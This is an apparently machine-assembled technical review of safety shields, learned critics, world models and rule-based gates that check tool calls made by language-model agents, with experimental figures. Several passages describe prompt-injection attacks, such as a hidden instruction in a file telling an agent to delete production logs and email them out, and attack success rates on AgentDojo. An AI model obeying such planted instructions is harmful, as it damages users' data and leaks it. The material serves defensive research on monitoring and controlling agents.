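The program builds the shield by first permitting every call in every state, then forbidding one call in one state at a time. It gives priority to forbidding calls where doing so would lower the risk a lot and hardly affect a normal agent, and it stops when the certified risk is within the chosen limit. The program always finds a solution, because it can forbid everything except HALT if necessary.

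The language model may use the whole transcript to choose its next call, but the shield restricts it to permitted calls, and by assumption the result depends only on the state and the call. If the model chooses at random among several permitted calls, its risk is an average of their risks, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Applying this argument backward from the last call shows that no model's risk can exceed V. The bound also covers a hostile model, or one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, so operators can replace the model without recalculating the bound.

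*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each state to true-or-false facts and estimates how a particular agent moves between states, so changing the agent's underlying model would require new data. In simulated household tasks, stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. *ProbGuard* learned each model of the agent's behavior from 30 runs, while the formal guarantee it cites would have required between 530 and 100,000.

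Baheri and Wei's guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. With δ = 5%, the certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because the logs were unrepresentative. The risk limit separately caps the chance of harm on each task. If that limit is also 5%, an agent could stay within it and still have a 99% chance of doing harm at least once in 100 independent tasks.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

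Baheri and Wei first checked the certificate on a simulated grid of 49 cells where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to travel between opposite corners in 16 moves without entering a block of nine cells in the middle, and 16% of its moves slipped. Without a filter, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block. Given 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10%, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The shield's exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, and an adversarial controller entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes.

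They then drew 100 new sets of logs and built a shield from each. The true risk was within both the certificate and the limit all 100 times, as it was in 100 more trials with only 2,500 episodes each. This is consistent with the stated 95% confidence. The certificate is also cautious. With 12,000 episodes, it averaged about nine times the true risk, partly because the method discards samples. The shield forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

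The second test used a simulated file system with six calls: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. The agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm in two ways. It could gain access to production without confirmation and then write or delete, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either.

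A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact gave these hazards zero probability because they were not in the logs. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller did harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield also certified a risk of 0.00, but the adversary did no harm. The shield forbade 4.2% of the 96 state-action pairs, and the competent agent still succeeded 99% of the time. A cruder filter that forbade every pair with fewer than ten samples was just as safe but forbade 80.2%. A Bayesian version forbade 8.3%.

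The protection came more from the researchers' list of possible outcomes than from the logged frequencies. With 4,000 samples, any permitted call that could do harm directly would have added up to about three percentage points to the certified figure. That figure was 0.00, so the permitted calls must have left almost no listed path to harm.

In the final experiment, seven controllers ran behind the same shield: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, with each size run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model to try again, and it halted the task after blocking four calls in a row. The table shows five of the controllers.

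| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, not random | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, not random | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not random | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
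| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of the seven controllers did harm in a total of 1,050 episodes. By the rule of three (see the discussion of rare harms), this puts the average harm rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence, and each controller's rate below 2%. The 3B model succeeded more often with the shield because it tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked the change, it went back for the confirmation. The smallest model always began with the forbidden call and never finished the task.

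These results are good evidence that the calculation works as intended, but much weaker evidence about real deployments, because Baheri and Wei wrote both the simulated file system and the facts that describe it, so the assumptions could hold by design. The tests also used only small models from 2024 and a single attack. The proof covers stronger models too, but they are more likely to find an outcome that nobody listed.

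### Do the chosen facts capture everything that matters?

The proof requires that, once the facts and the call are known, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. Suppose the facts omit whether a backup exists. The logged agent always made a backup first, so its 4,000 deletions did no lasting harm. A new model skips the backup, and its first deletion is permanent. The certificate would put the risk of each deletion at 3.2% when it is 100%. Both the numbers and the promise that operators can swap models therefore depend on this assumption.

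Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and call are known. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid, or in any of the 15 in the file system. When they removed confirmation from the list of facts, they found dependence in four of seven pairs, so the test can reveal an incomplete list.

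The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot show that a list is good. It would miss the backup problem, because a backup existed in every logged case. It covers only pairs with enough data and looks only one state back. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data. When the researchers added the previous call to the comparison, no pair on the grid had enough samples left to test.

Engineers can instead declare a tolerance η, the largest distance by which the transcript might shift the probabilities. This raises the certified risk over T calls by at most Tη/2. In the file system, the largest measured distance was 0.08, and chance alone could have produced 0.20. A real dependence of 0.08 could raise the risk by as much as 40 percentage points over ten calls, so the test can miss a dependence large enough to make the certificate useless.

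The filter also needs accurate readings of the system's state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study the opposite case, in which engineers know how the system responds but sensors may misread its state. They estimate the misreading rates from labelled examples, put an interval around each rate and block actions that might be unsafe in any state consistent with the readings. An agent on the internet could need to allow for uncertainty about both the system's responses and its state, for example if an attacker can forge a confirmation message.

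### Unlisted outcomes and environments that react

The guarantee holds only if the list of outcomes includes every possible one, though extra outcomes never invalidate it. Collecting more logs cannot ensure that the list is complete, because an outcome may be possible even if it never occurs in a large sample, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would probably reveal it. This assumption excludes accidents rarer than that minimum.

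Engineers could avoid the problem by listing every state as a possible result of every call. In the file system, each call would then have about 16 possible results. With 4,000 samples, β would rise to about 0.097, giving every call a plausible risk of at least 4.8%. The certified risk over ten calls would be nearly 40%, so a shield with a 5% limit would have to halt the agent almost immediately. The certificate is therefore useful only if someone can confidently identify results that most calls cannot produce.

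The guarantee also requires HALT to be safe from every state, which is plausible between two file operations but not partway through every task.

The last assumption is that a call has the same effect whoever makes it. This is usually true of a file system but may not be true of websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that sites treat AI agents differently from people, mostly by refusing access and rarely by changing the content. Neither necessarily breaks the certificate. A refusal may stop the agent from finishing its task, and deceptive text affects only what the agent chooses, which the proof already allows for. The certificate fails if the same call has different effects for different agents, for example if a payment service requires confirmation from one agent but pays immediately for a trusted one.

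Environments also change. A certificate computed from last year's logs does not cover a later software update that changes what a call does. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that standard confidence intervals assume samples from a fixed distribution. They propose intervals that can widen again when new data contradicts the old. These intervals adapt better but lose the statistical guarantee.

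### Earlier shields for uncertain models

Baheri and Wei build on research into uncertain Markov decision processes, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suilen and colleagues learned such ranges from data and computed the controller that performs best in the worst case. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, extended the approach to systems with continuous states, including a simulated spacecraft. They learned the dynamics with a statistical model, divided the states into a finite number of regions and built a shield that works for any controller. The idea of one guarantee for every controller predates Baheri and Wei's work, and they do not claim it as their own.

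Baheri and Wei say the main difference is that their method works with logs somebody else has already collected. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) had also built shields from a fixed dataset five months earlier, in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In a Pac-Man-like maze, controllers trained with Galesloot and colleagues' shield did better in the worst 1% of runs than controllers without it did on average. Their method still differs from Baheri and Wei's in two ways. It applies the error formula to however many samples the log contains, a step Baheri and Wei avoid by fixing the sample size. It also evaluates each action only by the risk from that point on, so it does not limit the total risk of a task.

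Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do limit the total, and they prove that their shield permits every controller that is safe under all the plausible probabilities. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can enforce a limit without interfering with some acceptable controllers, because Hamel-De le Court's shield also requires the controller to specify how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. A language model that only proposes tool calls doesn't specify this, so other software would have to.

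Their method needs a simulator that can run every action in every state, which developers of internet agents do not have. But their error formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives much tighter bounds than β for rare events. For a call that did no harm in 4,000 uses, the highest plausible risk is about 0.2% under their formula and 3.2% under β. Over ten calls, the certified risk would be about 2% instead of 28%. Baheri and Wei's certificate is therefore conservative partly because of the formula they chose, not only because of a lack of data.

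A shield can also keep collecting data while it runs. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, updated their shield every 1,000 training episodes. They found that a more cautious shield did not always lead to a safer controller. In a simulated aircraft task, the shield kept the learner on the first tolerable route it found, because the shield had too little data to approve a better one. They also let the learner make some random choices that the shield would have blocked. This produces the missing data, but the learner may take dangerous actions.

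Another of their tests shows why the length of the task matters. An agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one that could lead to harm at some point over the next 100 steps. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead, the trained agent came to harm in 40.1% of episodes, and with 100 steps it never did. A certificate for a ten-call task likewise does not cover harm that appears after the tenth call, such as damage from a program scheduled to run a week later.

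### From six calls to the open internet

β grows slowly as the system gets larger. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers had published for AI agents. If an agent could use all of them and engineers described its state with 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 186 billion state-action pairs. Because R appears inside a logarithm, β would less than double. But collecting 4,000 samples for each pair would take more than 700 trillion logged calls, and someone would have to list the possible outcomes of every tool in every state.

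The filter doesn't need samples for most of these pairs if it blocks them. This works for an agent with a narrow job. A company could give an invoicing agent ten tools, list the possible outcomes of each, log some months of normal work, and block anything unfamiliar that might lead to an irreversible payment. The company's engineers control the software behind the tools, so they can check the list against the code and permissions.

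On the open internet, a single tool that can send a request to any address can have almost any effect, depending on the server that receives the request. If the list of possible outcomes includes harm, the filter needs thousands of harmless requests before it can permit even a few. Those samples would come from servers that agents contacted in the past, so they wouldn't cover a new server set up by an attacker. If engineers leave harm off the list, the filter permits the request, but its certificate gives no assurance of safety. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments had this second problem.

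## Learned predictors of future harm

Counting logged outcomes only works for calls that agents have already made thousands of times. A neural network can generalise from its training cases to similar new ones, and researchers use this ability in two ways. A safety critic is a learned function that scores how close an action brings the system to failure, assuming the best recovery afterwards. It outputs only this single number, whereas a learned world model predicts the states that follow, one after another, so a filter can search them for failures.

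### The safety Bellman equation

A safety critic estimates from experience what Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes from a model, namely how close the plant will come to failure under the best possible control. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative inside the failure set. Whenever the plant receives action u in state x and moves to state x′, the training program adjusts the critic so that its score Q(x, u) moves closer to

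(1 − γ) · ℓ(x′) + γ · min{ ℓ(x′), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }.

Setting Q(x, u) equal to this expression gives the discounted safety Bellman equation. The minimum has the same role as in the exact method. That method needs the dynamics function F to calculate the next state, but here x′ is the observed next state, so the formula doesn't contain F.

The discount factor γ is set slightly below 1 to make the solution unique. Each round of updates then reduces the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 1, a critic that scores every action −5 would satisfy the equation as long as no margin is lower than −5, even though those scores imply that failure is unavoidable from every state.

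The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can detect a failure. Suppose the margin is 1 until the failure and −1 from then on, and an action leads to a state from which failure is certain n steps later. The score is then 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative for failures up to 68 steps ahead if γ = 0.99, but only up to six steps ahead if γ = 0.9. With either value, a filter that blocks negative scores would let through an action that makes failure certain 100 steps later.

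### A racing filter tested on 83 drivers

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) trained a critic in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator, without using the simulator's equations. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever was smaller. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps, which is about five days of continuous driving at the simulator's 30 decisions per second. A car stands still after a reset, which teaches the critic little about danger, so the training program first brought it up to speed and then deliberately drove it into hazardous positions.

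While a person drives, the filter picks the steering and pedal input closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ κ · V(x),

where V(x) is the score of the best available action and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. This works like a control barrier function, because the score may fall only gradually toward zero. An ordinary barrier filter needs a model to calculate the effect of each input, whereas here the critic has already learned it. If V(x) is not negative, the best action always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a solution.

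In the study, 29 people drove with this gradual filter, 25 drove with no filter, and 29 drove with a filter that used the same critic but took over completely at the last moment. Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. The researchers had not trained the critic against hostile opponents, because a filter that guards against the other car swerving into the driver's car would never allow overtaking.

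The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The gradual filter intervened more often (30.3% of driving time versus 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input by about 40% less on average, and drivers felt more in control.

The tests used the same simulated circuit, car and ideal weather as the critic's training. The study therefore shows that the critic works with unfamiliar drivers, but leaves its performance under unfamiliar physics untested.

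### ReGuard

*Human-AI Safety* proposed extending such filters to conversation. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave. The suggestion looks harmless, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter that predicts this could change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac, who wrote that proposal, later worked on ReGuard, a safety critic for language-model agents. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight language model, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. A language model normally scores every possible next word or word fragment by how well it fits. Training turns these scores into safety scores, so one network can both judge an agent's action and propose a recovery. The same ReGuard model can protect different agents without access to their internals.

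The main test of ReGuard used a simulated car that had to pass two round obstacles. ReGuard received a text description of the scene and output left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a reference controller trained in a similar way but with direct access to the car's exact state. Language models without special training did much worse. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting reached 39.5%, and GPT-4o reached 31.7%.

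ReGuard was less good at detecting when it could not recover. It correctly approved 99% of the actions after which its own recovery would succeed, but it also approved 44% of those after which its recovery would fail (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Pandya and colleagues explain that its scores were close to those of the reference controller but overestimated how well its own fallback would work.

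The comparisons also show why the critic has to learn from long-term outcomes. When a language model judged each action during training, the resulting controller succeeded in only 44.4% of runs. With labels from the reference controller, the same method reached 81.9%. Pairing this stronger controller with a classifier trained to spot actions that cause a collision on the next step hardly improved on the unfiltered agents, because the classifier flagged the danger too late for the recovery to work.

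In a second test, an agent could remove up to five items from an online shopping cart and had to bring the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard's untrained base model succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems, since seven successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate from 47% to over 99%. Pandya and colleagues suggest that models may already handle tasks like this one because such tasks are common in public web data.

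In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. But ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action, so the test measured how well ReGuard persuades rather than how well it predicts.

### How the missing model returns during training

Pandya and colleagues state that their method needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, and that this remains an open challenge for many kinds of agent. The safety Bellman equation contains no dynamics, but it requires each next state x′. A simulator that produces these states is a model of consequences, and the critic inherits its errors.

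Suppose engineers train a critic in a grid simulator that sets inertia to 4 seconds when the true value is 2. The critic learns to approve the same harmful disconnections as a look-ahead filter with that error in its model. Engineers can find and correct the number in the look-ahead filter's model, but they have to retrain the critic because the error's effect is spread across thousands or millions of network weights. They can make the critic more cautious by varying the inertia during training, but then they have to justify the range, as with any worst-case filter.

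A critic trained on the real plant needs no simulator, but the failures it learns from are real. The racing critic learned from harmless crashes, because the simulator put the car back on the track. Operators cannot reset a patient this way, or a payment that has already reached a stranger's account. Training on existing logs causes no new failures, but careful operators have few failures in their logs for the critic to learn from.

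### World models learned from camera images

Robotics researchers have tried learning the simulator itself. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets would be extremely hard to write, and the cameras cannot see inside the bag. They therefore used a latent world model, a neural network that predicts future states in a compressed internal representation. They built the filter in four steps:

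1. An encoder turns the camera images into a compressed list of numbers, the latent state.
2. A second network learns from recordings to predict the next latent state for each action.
3. People label the recorded images that show a spill, and a classifier learns a safety margin from the labels.
4. A training program solves the safety Bellman equation on predicted sequences, so this step causes no further spills.

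At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action and scores it. If the score is at or below a threshold, a learned recovery controller takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the robot to allow for errors.

With labels, nobody has to define a spill mathematically, which helps where the failure set is hard to define but easy to see. The filter can also react before the harm is visible. In a simulated test, a robot had to pick up a block without knocking over its neighbours. In one run, the filter recognised the failure at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, but they had not fallen completely until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the proportion with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

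For the Skittles test, the researchers recorded 1,300 sequences, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets. They trained a controller to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed during these demonstrations, so nothing fell out. With open bags and no filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

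The filter also worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, but that the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the filter was most misleading when a new object looked familiar but behaved differently.

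The filter's failure set is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a version that lets users change the set at run time by specifying an example of failure. The filter then treats any state that is similar enough to the example in the latent space as a failure. It still relies on the world model to predict whether the robot will reach such a state.

### When the training data contains no failures

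Gaps in the training data can make a world model too cautious or too confident. Nakamura and colleagues trained one for a simulated car on recordings that contained no right turns. The filter treated every state that the car could escape only by turning right as unrecoverable, which is overcautious but safe.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data in which a car never entered the rectangular zone it had to avoid. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter based on this prediction would approve the action.

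Their remedy, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several networks to make the same prediction and measure

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where each prediction is a probability distribution and H measures how spread out it is. If all the networks give the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel, because the outcome is random in a way that the networks have learned. If each confidently predicts something different, u is large, which suggests that they have seen no similar case. UNISafe counts any predicted step with u above a threshold as a failure and then solves the safety Bellman equation as before, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

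Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top one in place. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
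| UNISafe without separating ignorance from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe failed in one run in five, a third less often than the older filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. Its training data included failures, so it missed even some known hazards.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for u. It uses held-out examples to bound how often the filter misclassifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar, provided new cases resemble the old ones. It cannot bound the opposite error, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar situations. In a test with a simulated car and no recorded failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. The filter also gets no warning from u when the networks agree but are all wrong.

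### DreamGuard

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, apply a latent world model to software agents. They are mainly concerned with harm that builds up over several calls. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they leak the file. DreamGuard checks each tool call as follows:

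1. A language model with fixed weights converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed call into lists of numbers. It does not generate any text.
2. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary as each call arrives, combines them with its summary of the run so far.
3. The network predicts the latent state that would follow the call.
4. Two small networks score this prediction. One estimates the immediate risk that the call itself causes harm, and the other the accumulated risk that the run is heading toward harm.
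5. The filter combines the immediate risk with two running averages of the accumulated risk.
6. If the immediate risk reaches one threshold, the filter blocks the call. If the combined risk reaches another, it holds the call. Otherwise the call goes through.

Lin and colleagues train the accumulated-risk score by labeling the steps leading up to a harmful call. The harmful call and the one before it get a target of 1, the call two steps before gets 0.51, the one three steps before gets 0.26, and earlier calls get 0. Without the weights, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are the three inputs. Three risks of 30% therefore combine to 66%, so several weak warnings can stop a call that none would stop alone.

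In a live test, an agent based on GPT-5.1 worked through 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases with simulated tools. DreamGuard raised the safety rate from 18.75% without a filter to 72.92%, or 35 of the 48 unsafe cases. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 94.23% to 90.38%, a difference of two tasks. With TS-Guard, the best competing filter, the agent also completed 90.38% of the harmless tasks, but the safety rate was 66.67%, three cases fewer than with DreamGuard. DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per call across four offline benchmarks, because its summary stays the same size however long the run becomes.

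On one benchmark, the world model's predictions mainly helped the filter avoid false blocks. Without the prediction step, the filter scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one. Its detection rate barely changed, falling from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the share of safe runs it interrupted rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

DreamGuard performed much better when the test resembled its training data. On new runs from the benchmark that supplied this data, it detected 96.3% of unsafe runs and interrupted 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents facing malicious instructions hidden in their data, it detected 76.9% of unsafe runs and interrupted 29.4% of safe ones. The researchers had set its thresholds on safe runs from the first benchmark, so the calibration gave no guarantee for the second. In the live test, they set the target for false alarms at 60% of safe runs, so the calibration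 did not guarantee the small number of false blocks measured there.

DreamGuard also has no recovery controller. It can hold or block a call, but it does not suggest a safer one. This is enough for an agent that can wait, but not for one that must finish something it has already started.

### Language models as simulators

SafePred, by Chen and colleagues (2026), asks a language model to predict what an action will lead to and uses the predicted risks to decide whether the action is safe. This could help with a tool that doesn't appear in any log, because the language model may have read the tool's documentation. A person can also read SafePred's predictions, which are written in words, but can't read DreamGuard's latent states.

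In the live test by Lin and colleagues, SafePred had a safety rate of 41.67%, and the agent completed only 67.31% of the harmless tasks. On the four offline benchmarks, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per call, hundreds of times longer than DreamGuard. Lin and colleagues developed DreamGuard and chose the set-up, so SafePred might do better in the computer-use tasks for which Chen and colleagues designed it.

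A filter of this kind is only as good as the language model's predictions. ReGuard's driving test provides some evidence of how accurate these are, because Pandya and colleagues also asked ordinary language models to judge whether each action left a way to stay safe. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting flagged 92% of the unsafe actions but approved only 2% of the safe ones. Llama-3.1-70B approved 95% of the safe actions but flagged only 5% of the unsafe ones. Qwen-2.5-72B was close to guessing, at 52% and 58%. GPT-4o misjudged almost all of the safe and unsafe actions, which is worse than guessing and may mean it misunderstood the question.

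These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Performance at driving by coordinates is also a poor guide to performance on tool calls, because language models are trained on far more text about commands and websites. GPT-4o's result in the shopping test fits this explanation, though it is based on only eight carts.

Even an accurate simulator becomes unreliable over long sequences. If a language model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 60% of the time. A wrong step may not matter, but it can cause every later prediction to miss a hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle that has left the cameras' view. Its world model then predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path.

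### Why errors concentrate where nobody has recorded harm

Critics and world models both have to make predictions about calls that their data barely covers. Baheri and Wei's certificate counts a call with too few samples as possibly harmful whenever harm is a listed outcome. A neural network has no such rule, so it scores an unfamiliar call based on the training examples it treats as similar. In most logs, nearly all of those examples ended well. The most dangerous missing examples are therefore harmful calls that look like ordinary work.

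Optimisation makes this worse, because a controller that searches for actions with good predicted outcomes tends to find those whose outcomes the model overestimates. The filter's fallback has this problem too, since it picks the action with the highest safety score. Suppose no recovery will work, but the critic wrongly scores each of 20 actions as safe 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one action looks safe, and the fallback will choose one that does. Seo and colleagues saw this in the block test, where the older filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed them as recoveries.

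Engineers can check a learned fallback by simulating it before each use, as Black-Box Simplex does, but this again requires an accurate model. They can treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous, as UNISafe does, but the filter then intervenes much more often. They can also collect examples of the harm. This was easy when the harm was spilling a bag of sweets, because the robot could do it 150 times for the recordings. A hospital cannot harm patients to train a filter, and many of the harms that matter most on the open internet have never happened.

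## Rules and classifiers that judge the action itself

A filter can also block an action without predicting what the action would do. A company might forbid its purchasing agent to spend more than $100 at a time, or to delete anything outside one folder, even though most such actions would be harmless. For software agents, this kind of filter is a gate that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Some gates apply written rules, while others use a judge, which is a classifier (often a language model) that decides whether a proposed action breaks a policy.

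A gate doesn't need a model of consequences while the agent works, but whoever writes its policy has to think about consequences beforehand to know what to forbid. The policy writer also has to assume that an action's type and a few facts about it are enough to tell whether it is acceptable.

### Rules in AgentSpec

The simplest rules are permissions, such as a list of tools an agent may use. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing more selective rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

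In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer of $100 to the user's son Bob goes through, while a transfer to a new colleague called Bob waits for approval. Another rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not listed as safe to get wet. The list, which includes a houseplant but not a laptop, is a very small model of consequences that someone wrote down in advance.

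The pouring rule alone dealt with 96 of 250 dangerous household tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios based on traffic violations, a simulated car with AgentSpec rules always obeyed the law. Checking a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the household and coding agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

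The results for agents that write and run code are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, but by their own counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

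The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express rules against known hazards, but they provide little evidence about hazards nobody described. In a further test, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some of the rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples and left similar files exposed. One rule for the robot banned all pouring, which also prevented it from watering a plant.

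Developers could put such rules into the agent's instructions instead, but the agent may not follow them. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 580 scenarios, a check at execution worked better than instructions for every model tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The check corrected 19.9% of failures and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. For the stronger models, more than half of the failures were required calls that the agent never made, which a filter that only blocks actions cannot fix.

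### Rules about earlier steps

Many workplace rules depend on what has already happened. An airline may want its agent to look up a booking before cancelling it, and to get the customer's consent before charging a card. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate for such rules. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of call.
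- Every requirement that applies to the call is met.
- No rule forbids it.
- The gate could read all the data it needed.

Because of the last condition, missing data never counts as approval. Requirements can refer to the previous event, any earlier event, or a condition that has held since some event. The gate takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by stating that the customer agreed. A customer's consent covers one exact action and expires once the agent has used it.

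Sankar and colleagues wrote the gate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it allows a call only when the rules do. The proof does not cover whether the rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

A test of the gate used simulated customer service with 45 rules and five Qwen models of different sizes. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of about 1,400 conversations. With the gate they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% when the gate told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate reported only that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9%.

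In a second test, a blunt rule blocked legitimate work as well as attacks. The gate let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks, which tried to make the agent follow malicious instructions, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because many of those tasks required changing data. In telecoms, where few tasks did, the agents' success rate was almost the same without the gate (75.1%) as with it (75.3%), while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

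The gate also checks only tool calls. When the harm was in the text of the agent's reply, attacks on customer-service and travel agents succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

Some policies cannot be enforced by any gate, however well engineers write the rules. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a gate can prevent every violation of a policy without ever altering a compliant sequence of actions if and only if two conditions hold. Every violation must show up at some definite step, after which nothing could repair it, and the gate must have enough memory to recognise that step.

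A daily transfer cap meets this condition. For each recipient and day, the gate keeps a running total s. When the agent proposes a transfer of v, the gate blocks it if

s + v > c,

where c is the cap, and otherwise adds v to the total. If the cap is $1,000 and the agent has already sent $900, the gate blocks a transfer of $200 and allows one of $100. The violation would occur at the moment of the transfer, and the gate can see it coming from numbers it already has.

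The policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" does not meet the condition. Even a payment that has gone a year without confirmation does not violate the policy, because the confirmation might still arrive. But the gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. It may allow a payment that is never confirmed and cannot be taken back, or block one that would have been confirmed, so every possible gate fails one of the two demands.

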